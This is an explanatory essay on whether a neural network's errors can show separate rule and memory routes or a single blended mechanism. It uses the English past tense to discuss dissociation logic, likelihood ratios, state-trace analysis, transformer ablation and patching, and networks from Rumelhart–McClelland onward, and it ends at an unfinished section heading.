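# Telling separate from blended mechanisms in neural networks by their errors

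## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Nobody writes down the rules the program ends up following, so it is often unclear in what sense it has rules at all. This is least clear when the training examples are mostly regular but include exceptions. The English past tense is the standard test case. Most verbs add -ed, but about 180 do not, by the psychologist Pinker's count in *Words and Rules*. *Origins of Dissociations in the English Past Tense* frames the issue as whether regular and irregular verbs need separate mechanisms or whether one associative mechanism can produce both.

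A system might give "holded" as the past tense of "hold", as children do. Lecture slides from UC Irvine use the sentence "My teacher holded the baby rabbits and we patted them". Psychologists call this error overregularization, the application of the regular pattern to an exception, and there are two quite different explanations for it.

In one explanation of "holded", the system has a store of exceptional forms and a separate rule that adds -ed. Normally the system retrieves "held" from the store, which blocks the rule. This time it failed to retrieve "held", so the rule applied. *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), a study of children's speech, explains their errors this way. In the other explanation, there is no rule, and a single network learned all its verbs with the same connections. "Hold" sounds like the regular verbs "fold", "scold" and "mold", and thousands of less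 similar verbs also take -ed. Together, these verbs influenced the output more than what the network had learned about "hold" in particular.

Separate mechanisms and blended ones can produce the same wrong word. The question is whether a network's errors, taken together, can still show which kind it has.

### Modules, routes and blends

A claim that a system has separate parts needs a test, since anyone can divide a system in two and name the halves. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, counts two parts of a process as modules if and only if they are separately modifiable, meaning that each can change without a change in the other. The evidence for this is what he calls selective influence, in which a factor F affects part A but not part B, and a factor G affects B but not A. The lack of effect must also be general. If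 G leaves A unchanged only when F is low, the case for two modules is weak.

For the past tense, F might be how often the learner has heard "held". That frequency should considerably affect a store of exceptions but have no effect on a rule that adds -ed.

A **modular mechanism** has two or more components, each of which can be changed or removed while the others keep working. A **blended mechanism** uses one set of parameters for both rule-following and exceptional cases, with no part that serves only one of them. Pinker describes the classic example, a network that Rumelhart and McClelland published in 1986. It has one bank of units for the sounds of the verb stem and another for the sounds of the past tense, and every unit in the first connects to every unit in the second. Training on "cling" and "clung" strengthens connections that "string" also uses, and no separate part of the network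 contains the rule.

Philosophers and psychologists often use "module" in a stricter sense from Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) notes that later writers, including evolutionary psychologists, adopted looser definitions. Sternberg's sense is also broader than Fodor's, and it is useful here because it defines a module by what an intervention can do.

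Nobody observes the parts directly. Sternberg distinguishes a pure measure, which reflects only one part, from a composite measure, to which several parts contribute. The word a system produces is a composite measure. To infer the parts from it, one usually also needs a combination rule, which describes how the parts' contributions combine. Sternberg works through summation and multiplication, but selection and summation matter most for networks that mix rules with exceptions.

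A **route** is a path by which a system can reach an answer. Under **selection**, the system uses one route's answer and discards the other's. Under **summation**, each route scores every candidate answer, and the system chooses the candidate with the highest total score. Psychologists who study reading aloud have compared selection to a horse race and summation to two hoses filling one bucket.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the memory route gives "held" a score of m = 3 and the rule route gives "holded" a score of r = 2. Suppose also that, under selection, the system uses the memory route whenever m is above a threshold of 1.5.

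- As things stand, both arrangements produce "held". Under selection 3 clears the threshold, and under summation 3 beats 2.
- Weaken the memory to m = 1 and both produce "holded".
- Leave the memory at 3 and strengthen the rule to r = 4. Selection still gives "held", because the system never consults the rule. Summation now gives "holded", although the memory is intact.

So an error under this kind of selection means that retrieval failed, while an error under summation may mean only that the competition was strong. If the system instead picked whichever route had the higher score, selection and summation would give the same results on all three lines above. They would differ only where both routes support the same candidate, because only summation adds that support together.

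A blend has one score for each candidate, and that score depends on all the parameters at once, so there is no m or r to adjust. Algebra cannot settle whether a system is a blend or a sum, because anyone can write a score of 5 as 3 + 2. To count as routes, the 3 and the 2 must each correspond to something in the system, and an intervention must be able to change one without changing the other.

### Why errors carry information

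If a system always gives "held" as the past tense of "hold", an outside observer can learn almost nothing from that answer about the mechanism behind it. Two routes with selection, two routes with summation and a single blend can all get every verb right. Errors may be more informative, because different mechanisms can lead to different expectations about an error's form ("holded" rather than "helt") and its place (which verb it occurs on). Random slips are of little help, so the useful errors are the systematic ones, whose form or place an observer can predict from the input.

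But a single error is rarely enough to tell the mechanisms apart. As *Children's Acquisition of the English Past‐Tense* explains, one camp takes "stealed" as a child applying a formal rule, while the other attributes it to analogy with stored pairs such as "peel" and "peeled". In a 2007 post on the blog Field of Science, a researcher who had worked on a study of children's overregularizations reported evidence that girls' errors came from analogy and boys' did not. If that is right, two children can say "holded" for different reasons.

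The pattern of errors across many verbs is more promising. If retrieval failure causes the errors, they should cluster on verbs the learner has met too rarely to remember well, whereas errors caused by analogy should cluster on verbs with many regular neighbours. These predictions overlap, which makes the two causes harder to tell apart, and they depend heavily on how rich a memory each theory assumes.

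### The parts of a transformer

Most of today's large language models are transformers, and several features of the design affect what their errors can show.

A transformer takes in text as **tokens**, which may be whole words or fragments. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining these systems to non-experts, mentions a Llama model that uses four tokens for "Colosseum". The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and refines that vector through a stack of **layers**. Each layer has two kinds of component. **Attention heads** bring information to a position only from that position and earlier ones. **Multilayer perceptrons** transform the information at each position separately.

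The running state at a position is its **residual stream**. As Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain in their overview of the field, each layer adds its result to the stream and does not overwrite what was there. After the last layer, a final step converts the state into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the **logits**. A standard formula then turns them into probabilities, in such a way that the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits:

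p(a) / p(b) = exp(logit(a) − logit(b))

A logit gap of 1 makes token a about 2.7 times as probable as token b. This matters for testing summation because when two routes add their logit scores, their effects on the odds multiply, so a pattern that is additive on one scale will not look additive on the other.

The additive residual stream makes it easy for a transformer to sum the contributions of different components. One component can raise the logit for "held" while another raises the logit for a competing token. But later layers also take the stream as input and transform it in ways that are not additive, so the additions in the architecture do not guarantee that each route can be modified separately.

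The model produces one token per run, and each new token is added to the input for the next run. A model with no single token for "holded" has to build the word from pieces, perhaps "hold" and then "ed". In that case, the error occurs at the first token, when the model produces "hold" instead of "held", before any suffix has appeared. The "ed" that follows is an ordinary continuation.

### Ablation, patching and probes

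Psychologists mostly have to infer the parts of a mind from behaviour, but researchers can examine the inside of an artificial network directly. Three of their methods come up repeatedly in this subject.

**Ablation** switches off part of a network to see what fails. The experimenter can set the activity of some neurons to zero, or to its average over many inputs. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) mainly replaced the activity of chosen neurons with the values it takes on a slightly altered version of the problem, and they found similar results with zeros and averages. If a network has a separate store of exceptions, ablating that store should turn "held" into "holded" and leave "walked" unchanged. If it has a separate rule, ablating the rule should leave "held" unchanged and spoil the past tenses of verbs that were not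 in its training data. Neuroscientists call this two-way pattern a double dissociation.

**Activation patching** copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs both, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with the activity at one layer and one token position replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", the activity there was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else. Other papers name the prompts differently. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), for instance, calls the prompt that receives the patch "clean" and the one that supplies it "counterfactual".

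A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some quantity from a model's internal activity, without changing the model. One could train a probe to tell from the activity at "hold" whether the verb is irregular. Sawant and Krejčí point out a weakness of this method: information can be present without explaining how the model produces its output. A probe might well succeed on a thoroughly blended network, since its success would show that the network's activity differs between regular and irregular verbs, which is compatible with every mechanism under discussion.

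### What to look for inside a model

This matters in practice for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts and procedures a person can understand. Sawant and Krejčí describe its usual cycle as decomposition, then description, then validation. Decomposition depends on a guess about what sort of parts the network has.

If a model has separate routes with selection, a researcher should expect to find a component for the rule, a component for the exceptions, and a third that chooses between them. If the routes sum, the first two exist but there is no chooser. If the mechanism is a blend, the rule has no component of its own. A search may still return neurons that matter for regular verbs, but the same neurons will matter for irregular ones. The difference also limits repairs, because an engineer can delete an unwanted rule cleanly only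 if it has its own parts.

Failing to find specialised neurons does not establish a blend, though. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, make this point with small networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They compared two tasks with no computation in common, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In one type of network, most neurons contributed to both tasks. When the researchers assigned neurons to tasks and ablated each group, the separation between the tasks scored 0.00 on an index that weighs selective impairment against collateral damage. They then searched for directions in the network's activity, which are weighted combinations of many neurons, and ablated those instead. The score rose to 0.37 when they allowed only rotations of the original axes, and to 0.47 with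 a looser class of transformations. The network therefore had separable parts, but they were spread across neurons that each took part in both tasks.

That paper's evidence for pretrained language models is less direct. Saha and colleagues checked whether sentences with similar grammar, or with similar meaning, lay close together in the corresponding part of the model's activity. This does not show that one ability fails while the other still works.

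Han and colleagues ablated six large models across 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. They found that the four domains rely on largely distinct sets of neurons. But regular and irregular verbs both belong to language, so a separation between domains does not show what happens when a model writes "holded".

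## What an error pattern can prove in principle

Since either kind of mechanism can produce "holded", the error is evidence for separate routes only as far as they make it more probable than a blend does. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns this into a calculation. Write M for a modular mechanism, B for a blended one and E for the errors:

P(M | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | M) / P(E | B)] × [P(M) / P(B)]

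P(M) / P(B) is the odds on modularity before anyone looks at the errors, and P(M | E) / P(B | E) is the odds afterwards. Multiplying the first by the **likelihood ratio**, P(E | M) / P(E | B), gives the second. A ratio of 20 turns even odds into 20 to 1, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however strange the errors look. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, applies the same formula to evidence from brain-damaged patients and notes that such evidence can shift the odds without reversing them. For example, if the odds are 100 to 1 against separate routes, a ratio of 20 reduces them to 5 to 1 against.

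Showing that a rule route would produce "holded" supplies only P(E | M). Without a figure for the blend, it has no evidential weight.

### The "held" example in numbers

The term "modular" covers several mechanisms, and they don't all predict the same errors. Suppose a network has a rule route and a memory route, and both assign a probability to each of three possible past tenses of "hold". The numbers in this example are invented.

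| Past tense | Rule route | Memory route | Both, by summation | Both, by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| held | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.259 | 0.240 |
| holded | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| hilt | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.074 | 0.094 |

Under summation, the routes add their log-probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the products to total 1. For "holded" the product is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.090. The three products add up to 0.135, so rescaling gives "holded" a probability of 0.090 / 0.135 = 0.667. Under selection, the network in this example picks a route at random and takes the rule route 70.8% of the time. "Holded" then has a probability of 0.708 × 0.90 + 0.292 × 0.10, which is also 0.667, so the two arrangements produce it equally often.

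So the overregularization does not help distinguish summation from selection. Each "held" favours summation slightly, by a factor of 1.08, and each "hilt" favours selection by a factor of about 1.27. These factors multiply across answers, so their logarithms add. If the network uses summation, each answer adds an average of about 0.003 nats (units of natural logarithm) in favour of summation. This average is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, and therefore about 1,000 answers. Even then, roughly one in ten sets of 1,000 answers would favour selection by chance.

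Both columns of results come from networks with separate routes, but a blend with an adjustable score for each of the three words can match either column exactly. The likelihood ratio between the blend and the network it matches is then 1, however many answers a researcher collects. This limit applies even to language models, which, unlike children, can be sampled 1,000 times on one verb.

### Changing the item and the conditions

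Testing a different verb can give far more evidence than getting another answer for the same verb. Suppose that for "fold", both routes give "folded" a probability of 0.90 and two wrong forms 0.05 each. Under selection, the network produces "folded" 90% of the time, whichever route it uses. Under summation, the two routes' probabilities for each form are multiplied and then rescaled to add up to 1, so the probability of "folded" is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.994. The error rate is 10% under selection and 0.6% under summation. If summation is true, about 37 answers are enough on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favor.

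The difference arises because someone who believed in selection could adjust the 70.8% until it fitted the data for "hold", but adjusting it has no effect for "fold".

Changing the conditions helps with the harder comparison, between separate routes and a blend. In the table above, the rule route favours "holded" over "held" by 18 to 1, and the memory route favours "held" by 7 to 1. Summation multiplies these odds, so the network favours "holded" by 18/7, or about 2.6 to 1. Now suppose an experimenter can weaken the memory alone, so that it favours "held" by only 2 to 1, and can weaken the rule alone, so that it favours "holded" by only 6 to 1. These are the odds on "holded" against "held":

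| | Memory intact (7 to 1) | Memory weakened (2 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule intact (18 to 1) | 2.6 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Rule weakened (6 to 1) | 0.86 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Three of these cells determine the fourth. This is the selective influence that Sternberg requires, applied to odds. A blend could also produce 3 to 1 in the last cell, but it doesn't have to. Suppose a theory of the blend makes ten ranges of outcome equally probable, while summation allows only one of them. A result in that range then favors summation by a likelihood ratio of 10. A result outside it would count against summation, but not against separate routes in general, because routes with selection don't multiply their odds.

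How strongly a successful prediction supports a theory depends on how many other results that theory and its rivals allow. Iza and Konstenius make this point about neural network models of brain damage in *Theoretical Relevance of Neuropsychological Data for Connectionist Modelling*. A match between a patient's behaviour and a damaged model's is strong support for the model if damage could produce only a few patterns and other kinds of model don't have the same limits, but it is little support if damage could produce a wide range of behaviour.

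### Dissociations and resource artefacts

Much of the theory about inferring a system's parts from its failures comes from cognitive neuropsychology, which studies what people with brain injuries can and can't do. Its central concept is the dissociation. In a **single dissociation**, a patient does much worse on one task than on another. The psychologist Tim Shallice calls a single dissociation **classical** if the better score is within the normal range. In a **double dissociation**, a second patient has the reverse pattern. With neural networks, ablated copies of the network take the place of patients.

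Cut-off points can create an apparent dissociation from a small difference in scores, when a patient scores just inside the normal range on one task and just outside it on the other. For this reason, Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, also require a statistically significant difference between the patient's two scores. In their simulation, these stricter criteria rarely classified healthy people as having a dissociation.

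A significant difference can still be uninformative if one task is harder than the other. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, give the example that many people can walk normally but can hardly run, although both use the same body. Shallice calls such a pattern a **resource artefact**. Both tasks draw on one system, and when damage reduces what that system can deliver, the more demanding task suffers first. A network that loses "held" but keeps "walked" may have lost a store of exceptions, or it may have become slightly worse overall, which would affect "held" first because thousands of verbs support -ed and very few support "held".

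The standard remedy is to look for a double dissociation, on the grounds that there are presumably no people who can run but not walk. Shallice showed that this remedy needs care. Imagine one blended network in which regular verbs survive mild damage but collapse under severe damage, while irregular verbs decline steadily:

| | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A, mild damage | 95% | 70% |
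| Copy B, severe damage | 5% | 20% |

Copy A does better on regular verbs than on irregular ones, and copy B does the reverse, but A beats B on both kinds. Different amounts of the same damage are therefore enough to explain the table, even though it looks like a double dissociation. To exclude this explanation, Shallice requires each patient to do better than the other on one of the two tasks. Davies notes that even a classical double dissociation can fail this test if the differences between the patients are too small to be reliable.

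### State-trace analysis

Shallice's comparison is closely related to a more general method, **state-trace analysis**. The researcher plots each condition as a point, with its score on one task on the x-axis and its score on the other on the y-axis. If both scores depend on a single underlying variable and rise with it, the points must lie on a single rising curve, so a condition with a higher score on one task can't have a lower score on the other.

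Three invented networks break the rule:

| Network | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 50% |
| Y | 80% | 65% |
| Z | 90% | 55% |

Z is better than Y on regular verbs, so if a single variable determined both scores, it would have to be higher in Z. Z should then be at least as good as Y on irregular verbs, but it is 10 points worse, so at least two variables must affect the scores.

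The argument depends only on the order of the scores, so unlike the multiplication test above, it works on probabilities, log-odds or any other scale that keeps that order. The reversal must still be larger than chance variation. With one answer for each of the roughly 180 irregular verbs, a drop from 65% to 55% is about two standard errors, which is borderline.

Two variables can affect a network's errors without being two separate modules. Suppose X, Y and Z are blended networks of identical design. X is trained briefly on an even mix of regular and irregular verbs. Y is trained longer on the same mix, which improves both scores. Z is trained as long as Y but mostly on regular verbs, which improves its score on regular verbs and lowers its score on irregular ones. The two variables are the length of training and the mix of verbs, and both act on the same parameters, so there is no separate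 component for an experimenter to remove.

Two separate mechanisms can also be mistaken for one. If a network has a separate rule and memory, but every condition in the experiment strengthens both or weakens both, the points will still lie on one rising curve. Kadlec and van Rooij show formally in *Beyond Existence* that two processes, each serving only one task, will always produce this pattern if they always change together and in the same direction.

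A single variable can also produce a double dissociation between two tasks. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, designed a network that draws spirals when the strength of its feedback is below 2 and loops when it is above 2. The network uses 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. Damage that weakens the feedback by 5% lowers 2.05 to about 1.95, so the network can no longer draw loops. Damage that strengthens it by 5% raises 1.95 to about 2.05, so the network can no longer draw spirals. Each kind of damage impairs only one task, even though every unit contributes to both.

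Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, had already argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They proposed a stricter test, the **reversed association**, in which two scores move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. Loops and spirals fail this test because their scores only move in opposite directions. The three verb networks pass it, since both scores rise from X to Y, while one rises and the other falls from Y to Z.

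Dunn and Kirsner also thought that only processes that vary independently could produce a reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij disproved this with a counterexample. In a version of it without negative numbers, a single parameter p controls two processes, p₁ = p and p₂ = 1 − p², so raising p strengthens p₁ and weakens p₂. The score on task 1 is p₁ + p₂, and the score on task 2 is p₁.

| Dial p | Task 1 | Task 2 |
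|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.16 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.24 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 0.8 |

The scores first rise together and then move apart, though neither process can change without the other. A reversed association rules out a single underlying variable that moves each score in a constant direction. This is a stricter result than an ordinary double dissociation can establish, but it falls far short of showing that the network contains a rule and a store of exceptions.

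### The dispute over double dissociation

The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term in 1955, described double dissociation as "what is needed for conclusive proof" that two functions depend on different parts of the brain. Its later defenders claim less. Shallice complained in 1988 that psychologists had begun to treat explanations in terms of separate subsystems as "almost having the force of a logical inference". Davies, who quotes both remarks, denies that the field ever relied on a rule that a double dissociation proves there are separate modules. Following the psychologist Max Coltheart, he says researchers use inference to the best explanation, in which they list explanations and accept the one that best accounts for the evidence.

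Inferring mechanisms from errors requires assumptions about damage as well as about the mind. Coltheart assumes that an injury can remove or impair parts of the system but can't add new ones, and that all healthy people have the same parts. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, thinks the whole dispute should be about such assumptions. He asks which questions about the mind's architecture the evidence could settle under stated assumptions, whatever the true answer is. In his own simplified version of the problem, he assumes, among other things, that every possible combination of missing parts will eventually turn up in some patient. Artificial networks suit some of these assumptions better than people do, since an experimenter can remove any part of a network and start each time from an exact copy of the original.

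Davies replies that patient data need only shift the odds between theories, not identify the architecture. In his invented example, two patients with a single-route system would show a double dissociation with a probability of 0.001. A two-route system has two equally probable layouts. If both routes are spread over the whole brain, the probability is again 0.001. If each route has its own place, the probability is 0.1 when the patients' injuries are in different places and 0 when they are in the same place. With no information about where the injuries are, the average probability for a two-route system is 0.0255, which gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5 in favour of two routes. If a scan shows that the injuries are in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5. The scan adds nothing if the two routes are as likely as not to have swapped places between the patients.

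The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the 0.001 figure. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) gives several reasons to think that systems without separate modules for the two tasks could produce double dissociations more easily than that figure implies.

One of his examples is a person who can't eat prawns and another who can't eat peanuts. Their allergies form a double dissociation, yet the same digestive system handles both foods, apart from some small chemical differences. Two mental tasks could also share everything except one tiny component each. This is a good objection to the claim that the tasks use different systems, but a weaker one to the claim that the mechanism is modular in the sense used here, because a network with even a tiny component that serves only irregular verbs isn't a blend.

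Chater's example of two athletes is harder to answer. One has blisters from throwing the javelin but can still put the shot, and the other has the reverse problem. Both events use the whole hand, but they put more pressure on different parts of it. *Commentary on Thomas* describes neural network models of word processing with the same structure. One integrated system handles two kinds of item, but one kind depends more on one part of the system. Partial damage can then produce a double dissociation even though no part serves only one kind. Removing each part completely may be more informative, because losing a part that both tasks need should make both fail.

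He also considers people who compensate for an injury. Healthy people use their legs and right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. A person with injured legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit, and if the right hand is injured instead, the person can pick fruit with the left hand but can't write. This double dissociation comes entirely from the substitutes available. Davies points out that compensation doesn't contradict Coltheart's assumption, since the person may only be using intact parts in a new way. But a researcher who sees only the scores could still wrongly conclude that writing doesn't involve the legs.

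Shallice had an answer to examples of this general kind. He accepted that inferring modules from a double dissociation requires assuming that non-modular systems don't produce one. He thought this assumption reasonable for a large distributed network, where he considered a double dissociation most unlikely if each neuron had only a small influence on the output and the damaged neurons hadn't been chosen to produce the effect. Ganis and Chater designed their network of loops and spirals to meet both conditions, but they concede that one such system doesn't show that a large or biologically plausible class of systems behaves the same way.

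Chater and Ganis add an example in which the inference leads to the wrong modules. They studied an electronic circuit, a flip-flop that stores one bit. Depending on its mode, the circuit either repeats each symbol it receives or keeps producing one symbol and ignores new input. The closest thing to a modular description of its seven logic gates has one part that admits or blocks the input and another that stores the latest value, and both tasks use both parts. Chater and Ganis damaged the circuit in every way they could. Of the 30 lesions that caused a failure, 5 abolished only repetition, 9 only the holding of a symbol, and 16 both. From these results a psychologist would naturally, but wrongly, infer one module for repeating and another for holding.

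Two of the 30 lesions drawn at random form a double dissociation about one time in ten (2 × 5/30 × 9/30). Davies gives a double dissociation the same probability under separate routes in the most favourable case, when each route has its own place and the injuries are in different places. Using 0.1 instead of 0.001 for the single-route system in his example lowers the likelihood ratio from 25.5 to about 0.26, so the double dissociation would count against two routes. A flip-flop is a poor model of a brain, but it shows how much the result can depend on a guess about the rival explanation.

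Van Orden, Pennington and Stone raised a similar doubt in the title of a 2001 paper, *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?*. One reason for doubt is that the argument can become circular. If a researcher interprets every pure deficit as damage to one module and every mixed deficit as damage to two, no patient can count against the theory. Such a theory has to spread its probability over all possible outcomes, so none of them can raise its odds by much.

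The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Chater accepts that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. He mentions patients who can read familiar words but not made-up ones, which is a problem for some neural network models of reading. This argument relies on a low P(E | B), as Davies recommends. The two sides still disagree about how low that probability is for realistic blends, which can be tested by building them and damaging them. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, did this with a single-route network and attributed the double dissociations they found to the tails of a bell curve.

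Rare outcomes matter more when researchers search for them. From a later simulation of the same kind, Davies estimates that two randomly damaged copies of a single-route network have about a 1.3 in a million chance of forming a double dissociation between regular and irregular verbs. But the simulation contained 13,720 damaged copies, enough for 126 pairs to meet the definition. Anyone who examines enough patients or ablations will find a striking pair whether the system has one route or two, so the likelihood ratio for the mere existence of such a pair approaches 1. The frequency of each kind of failure, among lesions that nobody chose for their effects, is much better evidence.

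## Regular and irregular words: the errors of children and of trained networks

Intact systems also make errors, and an observer can count them without having to decide what to lesion. The longest dispute over what such errors reveal is about the English past tense, with evidence from children's speech and from neural networks trained on verbs.

### How often children overregularize

The standard figures come from *Overregularization in language acquisition*, for which Gary Marcus, Steven Pinker and colleagues examined 11,521 irregular past tense utterances in the spontaneous speech of 83 children. Errors like "comed" were rare, with a median rate of 2.5% of irregular past tense forms, according to the abstract in Pinker's *Publications by Year* (1992). The errors often began only after a period of correct use. Psychologists call this sequence, in which children get worse before they get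 better, U-shaped development.

Marcus and colleagues attribute children's errors like "breaked" to failures to retrieve the irregular form from memory. Their account builds on the division between rule and memory that Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince proposed in 1988. Marcus adds in *Why do children say "breaked"?* that adults make the same errors when their memory is under strain, and that many would say "strived" because "strove" is rare. Children have heard each irregular form fewer times than adults have, so they fail to recall it more often.

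This theory accounts for the U-shape, because a child who hasn't yet learned the rule can't apply it when memory fails. It also accounts for the low rate, because a child who knows "came" will usually retrieve it.

But a low overall error rate can come from very different patterns. A child could reach 2.5% by making one error in every 40 uses of every verb, or by getting half the uses wrong on a few verbs that make up 5% of all uses. Later researchers reported long periods of frequent errors in individual children, and errors on some verbs continued despite hundreds of correct uses. Even a cluster of errors on rarely heard verbs would not distinguish separate mechanisms from a blended one, since a blended mechanism also learns rare verbs less thoroughly.

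### The 1986 network and "ated"

David Rumelhart and James McClelland wanted to show that a network with no explicit rule could still behave as if it had one. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, describe their network in modern terms. It works in five steps:

1. The program cuts the verb into overlapping triples of sounds, with # for the edge of the word. "Keep" becomes #-k-ee, k-ee-p and ee-p-#.
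2. It replaces each triple of sounds with triples of sound properties, such as "vowel, unvoiced, interrupted". Each possible triple of properties is an input feature x, which is 1 if the verb has it and −1 if not.
3. Each output feature j adds up all the inputs, with its own weights w and a constant b, and switches on if Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ is above zero.
4. During training, the program compares the output features with those of the correct past tense and adjusts the weights of every feature that came out wrong.
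5. The result is a set of features, which may not match any word exactly. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore picked some plausible past tenses by hand, such as "broke", "brake" and "braked" for "break", and chose the one with the closest features.

They used 506 verbs, 98 of them irregular, and trained the same weights on all of them.

In a 1988 critique, Pinker and Prince estimated that the network ranked the correct past tense highest for only about 67% of verbs. Some of its errors were unlike anything people say. It gave "pang" for "ping", although children rarely treat a regular verb as irregular. It also gave "ated" for "eat", adding "-ed" to a form that is already past. Children say "comed" or "came" but rarely "camed".

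"Ated" combines the irregular form with the regular ending. A system that selects between a stored word and a rule should produce "ate" or "eated". In the 1986 network, step 3 turns each feature on or off separately, so the features of "ate" and of a final -ed can be on together. Children rarely produce such forms, which is good evidence that they don't work like this network.

It is weaker evidence against blended mechanisms in general, because the fault may lie in step 3 rather than in the shared weights. A network that chose each sound based on the sounds it had produced so far could learn to stop after "ate". Separate routes can also produce "ated", if the speaker mistakes "ate" for a present tense and applies the rule to it. Pinker explains the cases that do occur in children this way.

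Pinker and Prince also objected to how the network produced its U-shaped curve. Rumelhart and McClelland trained it first on irregular verbs and then added a large number of regular ones, because they held that young children know mostly irregular verbs. But a survey of speech to children found that the ratio of regular to irregular verbs stays constant while children are learning. *Overregularization in language acquisition* gives further reason to doubt the explanation, since the error rates of the children it studied didn't depend on the proportion of regular verbs in their own speech or their parents'.

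### Two replies

In the early 1990s Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman trained networks with more layers on artificial verbs of a fixed length. They also questioned the U-shape itself, arguing that there is no single dip across all irregular verbs. Many irregular verbs switch back and forth between the correct form and the overregularized one, each on its own schedule. If Plunkett and Marchman are right, the first "comed" doesn't mark the moment when a child acquires a rule. But failures of retrieval would also come and go, so the switching by itself isn't evidence for either side.

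McClelland and the neuropsychologist Karalyn Patterson replied differently in a 2002 exchange with Pinker and Michael Ullman. They argued that many exceptions are partly regular, which is easier to explain if one system handles both kinds of verb. Of the 182 English verbs with an irregular past tense in Ma and Gao's *How do we get there?* (2022), 12 change the vowel and add -t, like "feel" and "felt", and 10 change the vowel and add -d, like "tell" and "told". If exceptions are stored separately, the -t of "felt" has to be an accident, whereas a blended mechanism can produce it with the connections it uses for "worked". But the largest group, 125 verbs, only changes the vowel, so the argument applies to a minority of exceptions.

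### Recurrent networks and the end of the blended forms

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers trained the next group of networks from scratch on a few thousand words each. These networks are also dated, and they are tiny by the standards of current language models. They are still useful because they lack several faults of the 1986 design, so their results show which errors went away when those faults were removed.

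Kirov and Cotterell used an encoder–decoder network, a design from machine translation. One part reads the verb sound by sound, and another part writes the past tense one sound at a time. The probability of a past tense y₁y₂…y_N for a verb x is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(stop | y₁…y_N, x)

In this network, each sound depends on the ones before it, unlike the features in step 3 of the 1986 network. The data set had 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and the researchers held back a tenth of the verbs for the final test. The network made no errors like "ated". On irregular verbs that were not in its training data, its only errors were overregularizations such as "throwed". It got five of these verbs right, including "slung" for "sling", which it could have formed by following the pattern of "fling" and "cling".

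So the blended forms disappeared without anyone building in a separate rule. These forms seem to be evidence about how a system assembles words, and only indirectly about whether rules and exceptions share parameters. But Kirov and Cotterell say that their network's internal computations are opaque and that they cannot tell whether it contains two separable paths, so they don't claim that it is a blended mechanism.

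The network also switched back and forth, as Plunkett and Marchman had described. It gave "clinged" after 5 passes through the training data, "clung" after 11, "clinged" again after 14 and "clung" after 18, although the data stayed the same throughout. There was no clear dip in accuracy across irregular verbs as a whole.

### The same network, different errors

Invented verbs allow a stricter comparison between networks and people, because neither can have memorized the answers. The linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes made up verbs such as "rife" and "scride" and asked English speakers for the past tense. Kirov and Cotterell then compared the share of people who produced each form with the probability their network gave it. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.48 for the regular forms and 0.45 for the irregular ones.

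In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained 20 copies of this network, ten on each of two similar lists of verbs. Copies trained on the same list differed only in their random starting weights. All 20 learned the real verbs almost perfectly. On the invented verbs, their correlations with people ran from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones, so the original figures were near the top of these ranges.

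Networks with the same design, the same training and nearly the same accuracy can give different answers for "scride", so a difference between two systems' errors need not mean that only one of them has separate routes.

Corkery and colleagues also treated 50 copies of the network as 50 speakers and pooled their answers. The correlation with the human data was then 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. An older program by Albright and Hayes, which builds explicit rules from examples, fitted the human data better on six of eight measures. This doesn't show that people follow rules, though, because in Kirov and Cotterell's tests the program never preferred an irregular form for any verb, even the irregular verbs in its training data.

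### German plurals and Russian gaps

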